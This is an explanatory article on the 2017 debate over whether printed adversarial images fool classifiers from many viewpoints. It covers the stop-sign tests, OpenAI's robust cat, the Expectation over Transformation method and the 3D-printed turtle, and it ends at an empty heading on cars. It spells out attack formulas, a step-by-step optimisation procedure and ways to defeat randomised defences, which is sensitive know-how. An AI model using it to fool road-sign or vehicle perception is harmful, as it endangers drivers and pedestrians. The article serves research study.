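# OpenAI's July 2017 demonstration that printed adversarial images fool classifiers from many viewpoints

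## The claim that a moving camera defeats adversarial images

In July 2017 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether altered images could endanger self-driving cars. On 12 July Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois released a paper arguing that they mostly could not, because a car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles, and an altered sign fools the car's software from only a few of them. Five days later Anish Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, presented images that kept fooling a model as scale and perspective changed. The dispute was over a narrow, testable question, which was how well an attack still works when the camera moves.

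An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one label with a probability. A detector finds objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. A car needs a detector because a street holds many things at once. The Illinois group used a detector called YOLO. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, a single neural network (a model that learns its task from examples) that divides the picture into a grid. For each grid cell, the network predicts boxes, a confidence score for each box, and probabilities for the kinds of object that might be there. It processes the whole picture, so it uses the background as well as the object. It also has trouble locating small objects, such as a distant stop sign.

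An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, by a change called a perturbation, so that a model mislabels it while people still recognise it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (February 2017) repeats the standard illustration, in which a faint calculated pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. The post also mentions the danger that the Illinois group would examine, that a car could mistake a stop sign with stickers or paint on it for a yield sign. That would be a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label, whereas any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack. Most of the early attacks were white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker had the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and could compute with them.

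With the weights, an attacker can work out the gradient: for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of the wanted label. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the attacker's problem in one line. Given an original image x, a target label ŷ and a limit ε, find the altered image x′ that solves

maximise log P(ŷ | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

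P(ŷ | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, and the constraint lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the target's probability, returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit, and repeats. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each test image. They argued from the results that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

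The formula covers a single array of pixels that enters the model exactly as the attacker computed it. It has no term for a camera, and a picture on a road sign must be captured by one, so its pixels never reach the model unchanged.

### Printed images before July 2017

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered images with an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped each image out of the photograph and gave it to Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, changes every pixel value once, by a fixed amount ε, in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. With ε at 16 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, the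 classifier correctly classified 36% of the photographed altered images and 80% of the photographed clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate to measure how much of an attack printing and photographing undo. Among images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, it is the share that the model labels correctly again once the altered version has been printed and photographed. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method at ε = 16 and 72% for a targeted attack that takes many small steps toward the label the model rated least likely (in effect PGD). The targeted attack was the most effective on screen, where it left the classifier with 1% accuracy, but the least effective on paper. Their explanation was that repeated small steps produce subtle patterns of interdependent pixels, which printing and photographing break up.

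Distance and angle hardly varied in this test. The photographers pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. Software then used QR codes in the corners of the sheet to correct any slant and restore every image to its original size before classification.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported a wearable attack on face recognition. They computed a colour pattern for the front of a pair of glasses, printed it on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames. They wanted the pattern to survive ordinary movement, so they optimised it over a set of photographs of the wearer and shifted and rotated the frames slightly at every step. All three wearers escaped recognition in at least 80% of their pictures, though one needed larger frames against one of the two models. Passing for a chosen person was less dependable. One wearer passed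 for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of pictures, and another for the actor Clive Owen in 16%. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed their pose only slightly. Sharif and colleagues named lighting and distance among the things an attacker in the street could not control.

### The stop-sign experiments

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, set out to vary the camera's position, which earlier tests had kept fixed. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had found that running a classifier on a region of an altered image, instead of the whole image, restores almost all of the lost accuracy. They hypothesized that training makes a classifier tolerant of changes in an object's size and position, but that the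 perturbation stops working under those changes. A sign's size changes in every frame as a car drives toward it, so Lu and colleagues had reason to expect the attack to weaken. Athalye and Sutskever, on the other side of the dispute, also found that ordinary adversarial images stopped working after small transformations.

The Illinois group first took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car, varying the distance, angle and light. They altered them with three attacks: the fast method, an iterative version of it with 20 smaller steps, and L-BFGS, an older optimisation procedure that looks for a small perturbation with the desired effect. They aimed the attacks at YOLO for 100 of the photographs, and for another 30 at a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained on German signs and their other 150 photographs. They cropped the signs, printed the clean and altered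 versions on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. A4 is much smaller than an American stop sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. They ran YOLO on all the photographs, including those of signs altered to fool the classifier, which made that part of the experiment a transfer attack, built on one model and used against another.

The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because Lu and colleagues let the fast method change pixel values by up to 51, more than three times the largest change in Kurakin and colleagues' printed tests. They report that smaller perturbations worked even less well when printed.

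| Model attacked | Version of the sign | Signs found at 0.5 m | Signs found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector | Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| YOLO detector | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Sign classifier | Clean | 67% | 30% | – | – |
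| Sign classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Sign classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector supports the claim most clearly. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the clean printed signs and 29% of the altered ones, a ratio of 45%. At 1.5 m it detected 28% and 27%, a ratio of 96%, so the perturbation made almost no difference.

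That ratio is slightly misleading, though, because YOLO found the altered signs about equally often at both distances, and the ratio rose because detection of the clean signs collapsed. The destruction rate is better evidence because it is measured sign by sign, and it rose from 32% close up to 86% further away. The percentages fit counts of 21 out of 65 signs and 24 out of 28, so the base seems to be the clean prints that YOLO found at each distance, which is not quite the definition given by Kurakin and colleagues. Of the signs that YOLO could find, then, the attack hid about two thirds close up and one in seven further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the texture of the perturbation. The patterns computed against YOLO were fine-grained, and a camera of fixed resolution captures less fine detail at a distance.

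### The majority vote and the drive-by

Lu and colleagues suggested that a car's control system take a rolling majority vote of the detector's outputs over recent video frames instead of relying on a single image. If an altered sign fools the detector only within some band of distances, the frames from outside the band outnumber those from inside it. The car also first sees the sign from far off, where the perturbation is weakest, so the vote should already include many correct frames by the time the car is close enough for the attack to work. This is the best part of their case because it does not depend on anyone repairing the model. The car would still stop even if every frame remained open to attack in principle.

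The argument depends on the adversarial image working only within a narrow band of viewpoints. Lu and colleagues, discussing how to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, remark that a detector's natural errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent. Voting across frames usually corrects random errors, but it gives the wrong result when the same error persists from frame to frame.

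For a road test, Lu and colleagues printed altered and clean signs at poster size, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign, and drove toward it several times in a Lincoln MKZ with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO running on two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it detected a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and the group attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's natural error rate. They give no count of runs or frames and did not report trying the vote itself. Two frames a second is also sparse, since a car at 30 km/h covers about four metres between frames. Lu and colleagues thought the camera never got close enough to pick up the perturbation. That is reassuring for a driver, but the runs provide little evidence about a perturbation coarse enough to show from further away.

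YOLO often missed clean signs, which weakens the voting argument more directly. It found the sign in only 30% of the 100 original street photographs and 28% of the clean prints at 1.5 m. These rates are across different signs, so they do not give the share of correct frames in a single approach, which should improve as the car gets nearer. Still, the argument depends on correct votes from distant frames, and YOLO missed most signs at a distance even without an attack.

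In one of the six comparisons, the attack instead worked better from further away. For signs altered with the fast method against the classifier, YOLO's detection rate fell from 47% to 7% at the greater distance, and the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. The sample is tiny (22% fits two signs out of nine), but Lu and colleagues did not dismiss the result. They pointed out that perturbations computed against the classifier were coarser, and so easier to see from a distance, and concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. That is a weaker claim than saying that distance protects the car, and it could help an attacker choose patterns that work from far away.

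The Illinois group's attack on the detector also had a weakness. Detectors are harder targets than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the labels of many boxes at different scales, as NIST (2025), the American standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks. YOLO outputs a long list of numbers that includes box coordinates and confidence scores as well as class probabilities, and the group pushed the entire list toward values near zero so that the detector would report nothing. They conceded that this was "not an ideal method of attack", since much of the effort went into numbers that had nothing to do with stop signs. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had an attack that fooled both YOLO and a second standard detector. The July experiments on the classifier were meant as a check on this problem, but they used only 30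 signs.

Lu and colleagues studied angle far less than distance. In the laboratory, they moved a camera around one clean and one altered poster. YOLO classified the altered sign as a toilet from one angle, at a distance of about 20 cm, and as a stop sign from every other angle. They called this a simple experiment and left a thorough one for later.

None of the three attacks accounted for changes in viewpoint. Kurakin and colleagues had written a year earlier that their success rates were a lower bound, and that attackers who modelled the printing and photographing while computing the perturbation should do better. The Illinois tests included no such attack. The Illinois group was accordingly more careful in its abstract than in its title, referring to "current constructions" and ending by asking whether anyone could build an image that stays adversarial under many or most viewing conditions.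 They wrote that such a construction should offer real insight into how deep networks represent patterns, and that if none was possible, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

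## OpenAI's printed cat and the method behind it

Athalye answered the Illinois group's closing question with a photograph of a tabby cat, altered so that a classifier kept labelling it "desktop computer" across a range of scales and angles. A week later, Jack Clark (2017) gave the background in *Issue 52* of his newsletter, Import AI. OpenAI, where Clark worked, was already interested in adversarial examples, so its researchers "ran a few experiments" on the claim about moving cameras. Clark headed the item "Yes, you do still need to worry about adversarial examples". He described the software in the Illinois paper as a classifier, but Lu and colleagues had written mainly about detectors, and the cat was a test of a classifier only.

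Athalye alone signed the post. On 24 July he and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, released *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, a three-page paper that named the method Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok published a much longer version under the same title in 2018, and thanked Sutskever for comments on early parts of the work. This later team made the better-known 3D-printed turtle, but the cat comes from the 2017 work.

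### From one view to many

The post begins with evidence for the other side. Athalye used PGD, a standard method, to alter the cat photograph until the classifier Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". When he enlarged the altered image by a factor of only 1.002, "tabby cat" again became the more probable label. Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so enlarging one that much about its centre moves even the outermost pixels by only about 0.3 of a pixel, too little for anyone to see. But enlarging software computes each new pixel by blending neighbouring ones, and this was probably enough to spoil the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues had given a similar explanation for the poor results of their many-step attack on printed images.

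Athalye then computed the perturbation for a version of the classifier that rescaled its input by a random amount before labelling it, rather than for a single view of the cat. The resulting picture fooled Inception v3 across the whole range of scales. The attack still worked when he changed only the cat's pixels. This restriction matters for physical attacks because someone who tampers with a sign cannot change the street behind it.

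For the last image in the post, he added random rotations, translations, noise and shifts in overall brightness. He tested it on new random transformations from the same ranges, so the picture had to work in views that hadn't been used to make it.

### How Expectation over Transformation works

The ordinary attack looks for the altered image x′ that maximises log P(ŷ | x′), the log-probability of the target label, within the limit ε. EOT keeps the limit and replaces the single view with an average:

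maximise E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t is one transformation, such as "enlarge by a factor of 1.3 and turn ten degrees to the left", T is the distribution from which the attacker draws transformations, and E is the average over those draws. The classifier now receives t(x′), the transformed picture, and the attacker wants it to give the target label a high score on average.

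An invented example with three zooms shows how this changes the choice of image. Suppose the attacker is deciding between image A and image B, and the classifier gives the target label these probabilities:

| Zoom | Image A, probability | Image A, log | Image B, probability | Image B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 2× | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 3× | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
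| Average | | −2.61 | | −0.29 |

PGD at the first zoom picks A, because −0.01 is higher than −0.22, and never evaluates the other two rows. EOT picks B, which is slightly worse at the first zoom but far better at the others.

The logarithm is useful here because it heavily penalizes any view in which the target probability is close to zero. Suppose one image has target probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001 at three zooms, and another has 0.60 at all three. The first has the higher average probability (0.66 against 0.60) but a much lower average log (−2.31 against −0.51), so the second scores higher under EOT. The classifier gives the second image the target label at every zoom, since a label with more than half the probability must rank first.

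An image can have a good average and still fail in some views. If it scored 0.99 in 99 views and 0.001 in the hundredth, its average log would be −0.08, better than image B's. Athalye called his final cat "invariant" to the whole distribution of transformations, but optimizing the average doesn't guarantee that. Occasional failures matter little against the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed, because an attacker only has to fool the classifier in most frames.

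To maximise the average, the attacker needs its gradient. This turns out to be easy, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] = E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ ∇ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ]

Suppose brightening one pixel slightly would raise the target's log-probability by 0.03 at the first zoom, lower it by 0.01 at the second and raise it by 0.01 at the third. The average log-probability would then rise by 0.01, the mean of the three changes, so the attacker brightens the pixel. This works because the attacker fixes the distribution T beforehand, so it does not change with the image. A real distribution contains infinitely many zooms and angles, but the attacker can estimate the average gradient from a few random ones. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

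The attacker must also trace each gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels. In the 2018 version of Athalye and Sutskever's paper, the two-dimensional transformations have the form t(x) = Ax + b. The matrix A contains how much each original pixel contributes to each pixel of the transformed picture, and b adds effects such as brightness or noise. If g is the gradient for the transformed picture, multiplying it by the transpose of A gives the gradient for the original, Aᵀg.

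1. Start with the original image.
2. Draw a few transformations at random and apply each to the current image.
3. For each transformed picture, compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the current image, and average the results.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction of that average.
5. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit.
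6. Draw new transformations and repeat.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye published code for the procedure, using a cat photograph and "guacamole" as the target. His ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The target's probability rose from about 1.5% at the tenth step to 99% at the hundredth, and he could see no difference between the altered picture and the original. Rotating the picture by 22.5 degrees made the attack fail. For the EOT version, he took 300 steps, averaging at each step over ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction. The classifier still labeled this picture guacamole, with high confidence, at 22.5 degrees.

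Making the image tolerate rotation therefore took 3,000 gradient computations instead of 100, about thirty times as much work in this case, on a model whose weights anyone could download. Athalye also raised the limit on pixel changes from 2 to 8, so the demonstration does not show how much the averaging helped and how much the larger perturbation did.

### How well the method worked

The 2018 version of Athalye and Sutskever's paper contains a much larger test. The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, picked a random target label for each, and used EOT to make versions meant to get that label despite rescaling, rotation, translation, noise and changes in brightness. They then tested each altered picture under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of these views, a share the paper calls adversariality, and the correct label in 0.9%.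 It labelled the originals correctly in 70% of views and gave them the target label in 0.01%.

The transformations were fairly mild, with scales from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. By comparison, a sign appears a third as large at 1.5 m as at 0.5 m, the two distances used in the Illinois laboratory. The 96.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about a car's whole approach to a sign.

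It is important to draw new transformations at every step, because an optimiser given the same five zooms each time could find a pattern tuned to only those five, just as ordinary PGD finds one tuned to a single view. In the post, Athalye describes his method as optimising over a "large ensemble" of classifiers, which might suggest a fixed set. He meant classifiers that transform their input at random, so he was describing EOT.

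The same reasoning applies to defences that transform an image at random before classifying it. An attacker who knows about such a defence can include its transformations in T and average over them like any others. The 2018 paper draws this conclusion and cites a separate study, by Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, that used EOT to get past several published defences. A moving camera also transforms the image, and an attacker can estimate roughly which distances and angles it will pass through.

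These figures all come from software, and there is less evidence for flat pictures on paper. The later team announced its turtle in labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), where it also reported that the method produces printouts that fool the classifier at any angle. It gave no count of successful views for the printouts, and the physical tests in the 2018 paper used 3D-printed objects. Neither source therefore gives a success rate for printed pictures to compare with the percentages from Kurakin and colleagues or Lu and colleagues.

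### What was new

Printed adversarial images had existed for a year by then. In the turtle announcement, labsix acknowledged that Kurakin and colleagues' printouts had already worked from a single viewpoint, but complained that some researchers had still dismissed physical attacks since. The cat worked from a wide range of viewpoints, and the classifier kept giving it the label OpenAI had chosen. Kurakin and colleagues had also printed images from a targeted attack, but their destruction rate measured how often the correct label came back, so an image that changed from the target label to another wrong label still counted as a success.

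The 2018 paper calls EOT the first algorithm to produce robust adversarial examples, meaning single images that stay adversarial over a whole distribution of transformations. The claim is fair if it rests on the word "distribution", because the idea of optimising for more than one view was older. Sharif and colleagues applied small random shifts and rotations to their glasses in 2016, which amounts to EOT on a very small scale. The 2018 paper omits those shifts and describes their method as optimising over a fixed set of head-on portraits. According to the same paper, Evtimov and colleagues, who made altered stop signs at about the same time as the cat, also worked from a fixed set of photographs.

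Athalye and Sutskever contributed a general method. An attacker can add any transformation to the average if they can write it down and differentiate through it, without first photographing the object under every condition. This made it possible to extend the method from flat pictures to solid objects, and other researchers soon adopted it. Tom Brown and colleagues used EOT to design a printed patch that makes a classifier output "toaster" when someone places the patch in a scene.

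### The visible changes

The Illinois group compared the two cat pictures in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), released in October. In the cat made for different scales alone, they saw some blurring of the fur that most people would probably miss. The cat made for different scales and orientations had "significant visible artifacts", and they thought nearly everyone would notice the tampering.

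The observation fits the 2018 paper's finding that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. An image that tolerates rotation of up to 30 degrees needs less alteration than one that must also tolerate translation and rescaling. The paper acknowledges that some of its own images were noticeably altered. It also says that EOT can fail outright if the attacker permits too small a change or demands tolerance of too wide a range of transformations. In its extreme example, no image could stay adversarial under a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

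To keep changes less conspicuous, they replaced the fixed limit ε with a penalty:

maximise E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB codes colours so that the distance between two codes roughly matches how different the colours look to people. The second term therefore measures the visible difference between the altered and original pictures after the same transformation is applied to both, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Raising λ keeps the altered picture closer to the original but weakens the attack.

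How much the artifacts matter depends on the threat. A visibly altered picture can still be adversarial in the usual sense if people recognise what it shows. Lu and colleagues' own example of the danger, in the October paper, was a template and a can of spray paint that would make a detector read a stop sign as a yield sign. People would notice the fresh paint, but the car would still misread the sign. Their complaint about the artifacts matters more if an attacker needs the altered sign to stay up for weeks without anyone reporting it.

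The changes also raise the question of how absurd the classifier's mistake was. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reproduced the cat in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* and remarked that it contains features that seem computer-like to people. The faint pattern on the well-known panda has no such resemblance to its target, even when magnified. They noticed the same tendency in the toaster patch and in their own pictures of cats altered to pass for dogs, which looked more dog-like the more models the attack had to fool at once. A plausible explanation is that a perturbation that has to work across many views or models can't rely on the quirks of any one of them, so the patterns that remain are more likely to resemble the target.

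Elsayed and colleagues considered two interpretations of the computer-like features. Such images might come closer to fooling people, or they might simply come closer to being pictures of computers, which would make "desktop computer" a less outlandish label for the altered cat than it first appears. They tested the first possibility on 38 volunteers, who saw pictures only briefly, and found that images made to fool many models influenced the volunteers' answers. In a later experiment, Google DeepMind (2024) showed people two altered copies of a photograph of a vase, one that a model labelled "cat" and one that it labelled "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, and participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but they picked the copy the model had labelled "cat" more often than chance would predict.

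## The 3D-printed turtle and its measured success

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok first released the longer version of Athalye and Sutskever's paper on 30 October 2017, with 3D-printed objects as its main result. All four belonged to the research group labsix, and all but Kwok were also at MIT. They submitted the paper to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and a revised version appeared at another, ICML, in July 2018.

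The same surface of a flat picture is visible from every position in front of it, but a turtle's shell is visible from above and its belly from below. An attack meant to work from all around therefore needs a pattern that covers the whole object and succeeds whichever part faces the camera.

### From a picture to a texture

The attacker changes the object's texture but not its shape. The texture is the flat image wrapped around a 3D model to colour it. The classifier receives a picture of the object rather than the texture itself, so the team treated rendering (computing what a camera would see from a given position) as the transformation in Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

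EOT needs a gradient through every transformation, and a 3D renderer is complicated software. The team avoided differentiating through it. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted mix of a few texture pixels, and the weights don't depend on the colours. Rendering one pose therefore has the same form as the flat transformations:

t(x) = Mx + b

Here x is the texture, M contains the weights and b supplies the background. An ordinary renderer determines M by working out which point of the texture lands on which pixel. M changes with each pose, but the gradient with respect to the texture is always Mᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the rendered image.

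Suppose one pixel of the picture is 70% texture point 1 and 30% texture point 2, while texture point 3 is on the far side of the turtle. If brightening that pixel by one unit would raise the target's log-probability by 0.10, then brightening point 1 by one unit would raise it by 0.07 through that pixel, and brightening point 2 by one unit would raise it by 0.03. Brightening point 3 would have no effect in this view because the point is out of sight. A single view therefore gives the attacker no information about the hidden parts of the texture, but averaging over random poses provides it.

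For simulated objects, the team sampled any rotation, small sideways shifts, a narrow range of camera distances and a plain background of random colour. For objects it planned to print, it added camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in the printer's colours. The ranges were wide enough that printing errors alone could turn a red value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, into anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The team found large colour errors in its prints and expected that a more accurate printer would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

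They also used the LAB colour penalty instead of a fixed limit on each pixel. In the October experiments, the team tried four preset penalty weights on each simulated object.

### The results

The October version tested five 3D models with 20 random target labels each, for a total of 100 simulated objects, and rendered each object from 100 random views. The ICML version doubled the number of objects to 200, and average adversariality fell slightly, from 84.0% to 83.4%.

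For the physical test, the team printed a turtle and a baseball, randomly choosing "rifle" as the turtle's target label and "espresso" as the baseball's. They took 100 photographs of each object. Inception v3, the same classifier as before, had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
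| 100 simulated objects (October 2017) | 84.0% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

EOT was much less reliable on simulated objects than on flat images, a difference the averages don't show. Even the worst of the 1,000 flat images got its target label in 80.1% of views. Among the simulated objects in October, that rate ranged from 0% to 100%. EOT usually worked on a solid object, but an attacker would have to check whether it worked for a given object and label.

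The caption to the paper's opening picture describes the turtle as altered to classify as a rifle "at every viewpoint". labsix used the same phrase in its announcement, and wrote that the baseball classifies as an espresso "at every angle". The team's results contradict both statements, because the classifier gave some other label to 18 photographs of the turtle and 41 of the baseball. It recognised the turtle in only two photographs, so "at every viewpoint" would be nearly right for the weaker claim that the turtle went unrecognised.

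For an attacker who only needs the object to go unrecognised, the attack succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball ones. Many of the incorrect labels other than the target were close to it in meaning. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The perturbation was evidently pushing the classifier toward a group of related labels, and sometimes one other than the target ranked first.

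These rates are also high enough to cast doubt on the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed. If the 100 turtle photographs were frames of a video, "rifle" would win easily, and "espresso" would win for the baseball too. But a moving camera doesn't collect a balanced sample of views. If the ten correctly classified baseball photographs all showed one side of the ball, the classifier would keep getting the right answer while the camera stayed on that side. The totals don't show whether the correct classifications cluster in this way.

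The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, so the views were not a random sample, and a footnote in the ICML version gives this as the reason for avoiding the word "random". The 82% is therefore the rate for one set of photographs, which were not drawn from a defined population of views. It also comes from one object and one classifier whose weights the team had. The paper does not test the prints against a model that the attacker could not inspect.

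The ICML version is more measured in places. In October, the four researchers wrote that they "definitively" showed a real threat in the physical world. In the ICML conclusion, they wrote that their results suggest adversarial objects are "a practical concern", even when seen from "a variety of angles and viewpoints". The later wording fits the evidence much better.

### The fixed-distance criticism

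Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the original Illinois paper's four authors, objected in December 2017 that the camera had stayed at a roughly fixed distance from the turtle. The turtle paper's settings support this. While computing the texture, the team sampled camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0. These are the 3D software's units, not metres, so only the ratio is meaningful. The furthest camera was just 1.2 times as far away as the nearest.

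For comparison, distances in the Illinois laboratory tests varied by a factor of three, and a car's distance from a sign changes by a factor of five as it approaches from 50 m to 10 m. Even the flat images in the same paper had a wider range of sizes than the turtle, from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, so the turtle was an easier test on distance. The paper acknowledges that EOT guarantees nothing for views outside the sampled range.

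The turtle was the stronger test of viewing angle. The Illinois group had moved a camera around a single altered poster and left a thorough test for later, whereas the turtle's texture had to work under any rotation. Because the two sides had mostly measured different things, the turtle rebuts the claim that a change of angle protects a classifier but does little to rebut the claim about distance.

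Could the team simply have sampled a wider range of distances? Nothing in the method prevents it, but the perturbation would probably have had to grow. For each view v, let S<sub>v</sub> be the set of textures that get the target label in that view. A texture that works in every view must belong to all of these sets at once:

x′ ∈ S<sub>1</sub> ∩ S<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ S<sub>n</sub>

Adding a view can only shrink this intersection or leave it unchanged, so the workable texture closest to the original either stays the same or gets further away. This is a simplification, because EOT maximises an average and tolerates a few failures, but adding views still tends to push the texture further from the original.

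The measurements support this. In the ICML version, solid objects generally needed larger perturbations than flat images. In the October figures, the average change per pixel was about 16% larger for the simulated objects, yet the classifier still gave them the target label less often. A sign that has to work from 50 m down to 10 m would face a further difficulty, because the camera cannot pick up fine detail from far away. These problems suggest that such a sign would need coarser and more visible markings than the turtle's, though they don't rule it out. The turtle provides no evidence about how visible the markings would have to be.

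### Defences that transform the picture at random

An attacker can also use EOT to average over random changes that a defender's software makes to an image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested this on published defences, including some that randomly resize or crop every image before classifying it.

One of the defences Athalye and colleagues attacked came from Xie and colleagues. It enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 pixels and placed it at a random position within a 331-pixel frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at every step. Accuracy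 fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times. The earlier attack had failed because it fitted its perturbation to the fixed set.

The same approach defeated random cropping and a defence that switches off parts of the network at random, for which averaging ten gradients per step was enough. Other successes in the study came from Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients for defences that include steps with no usable gradient. Of the nine defences they examined, the researchers broke six completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which teaches the model on adversarial examples and doesn't depend on randomness, kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small images.

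Simple random transformations still fail in recent tests. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attacked BaRT, a defence that applies random blurs, noise and colour shifts. With BaRT, Inception v3 classified 61.4% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Under an attack combining PGD, EOT and BPDA, its accuracy fell to 11.2%, and three other models using BaRT scored between 5% and 7%. Guesmi and Shafique argue that the gradients through different random transformations point in similar directions, so averaging them gives the attacker a clear direction. They trained a set of filters to have gradients that point in different directions, and this defence kept about 48% to 57% accuracy against attacks using EOT.

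Random smoothing also fails in a newer setting. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) examined attacks on a measure of a model's confidence in its answers about images. Smoothing appeared to stop an attack designed without it in mind, but an EOT attack designed to account for it had up to nineteen times the effect.

EOT has more trouble when the randomness changes the picture heavily. Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, which can produce a noticeably different picture each time. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured 71.9% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 59.3% with EOT. When they fixed the random draws and gave them to the attacker, accuracy fell to 23.7%. The perturbation EOT found correlated only weakly (0.17) with the best one for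 a given draw. A real attacker would not know the draw, so the 23.7% measures how much protection remains without the randomness, not how well such an attacker could expect to do.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) nevertheless broke this kind of defence without knowing its random draws. They corrected errors in earlier attacks' gradient calculations and purified each image ten times. When a single wrong label among the ten counted as a success for the attacker, the best-known version of the defence kept 17% accuracy. A majority vote over the ten copies raised this to 39%. They then replaced pixel-by-pixel changes with smooth ones spread over neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily remove, and accuracy under the vote fell to about 3% or less. Lu and colleagues had similarly found in 2017 that their coarser perturbations held up better at a distance.

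Later defences do better against this attack. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purification methods against EOT averaged over 20 samples, and substantially higher accuracy for its own method. EOT can also work without gradients if the attacker submits the same picture repeatedly and averages the scores returned. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), this succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70% of the time against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the classifier's scores by a random factor, did considerably better. Widening the range of factors lowered the attacker's success further, because the attacker needed more queries to estimate the true scores.

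## Whether the result carries over to cars

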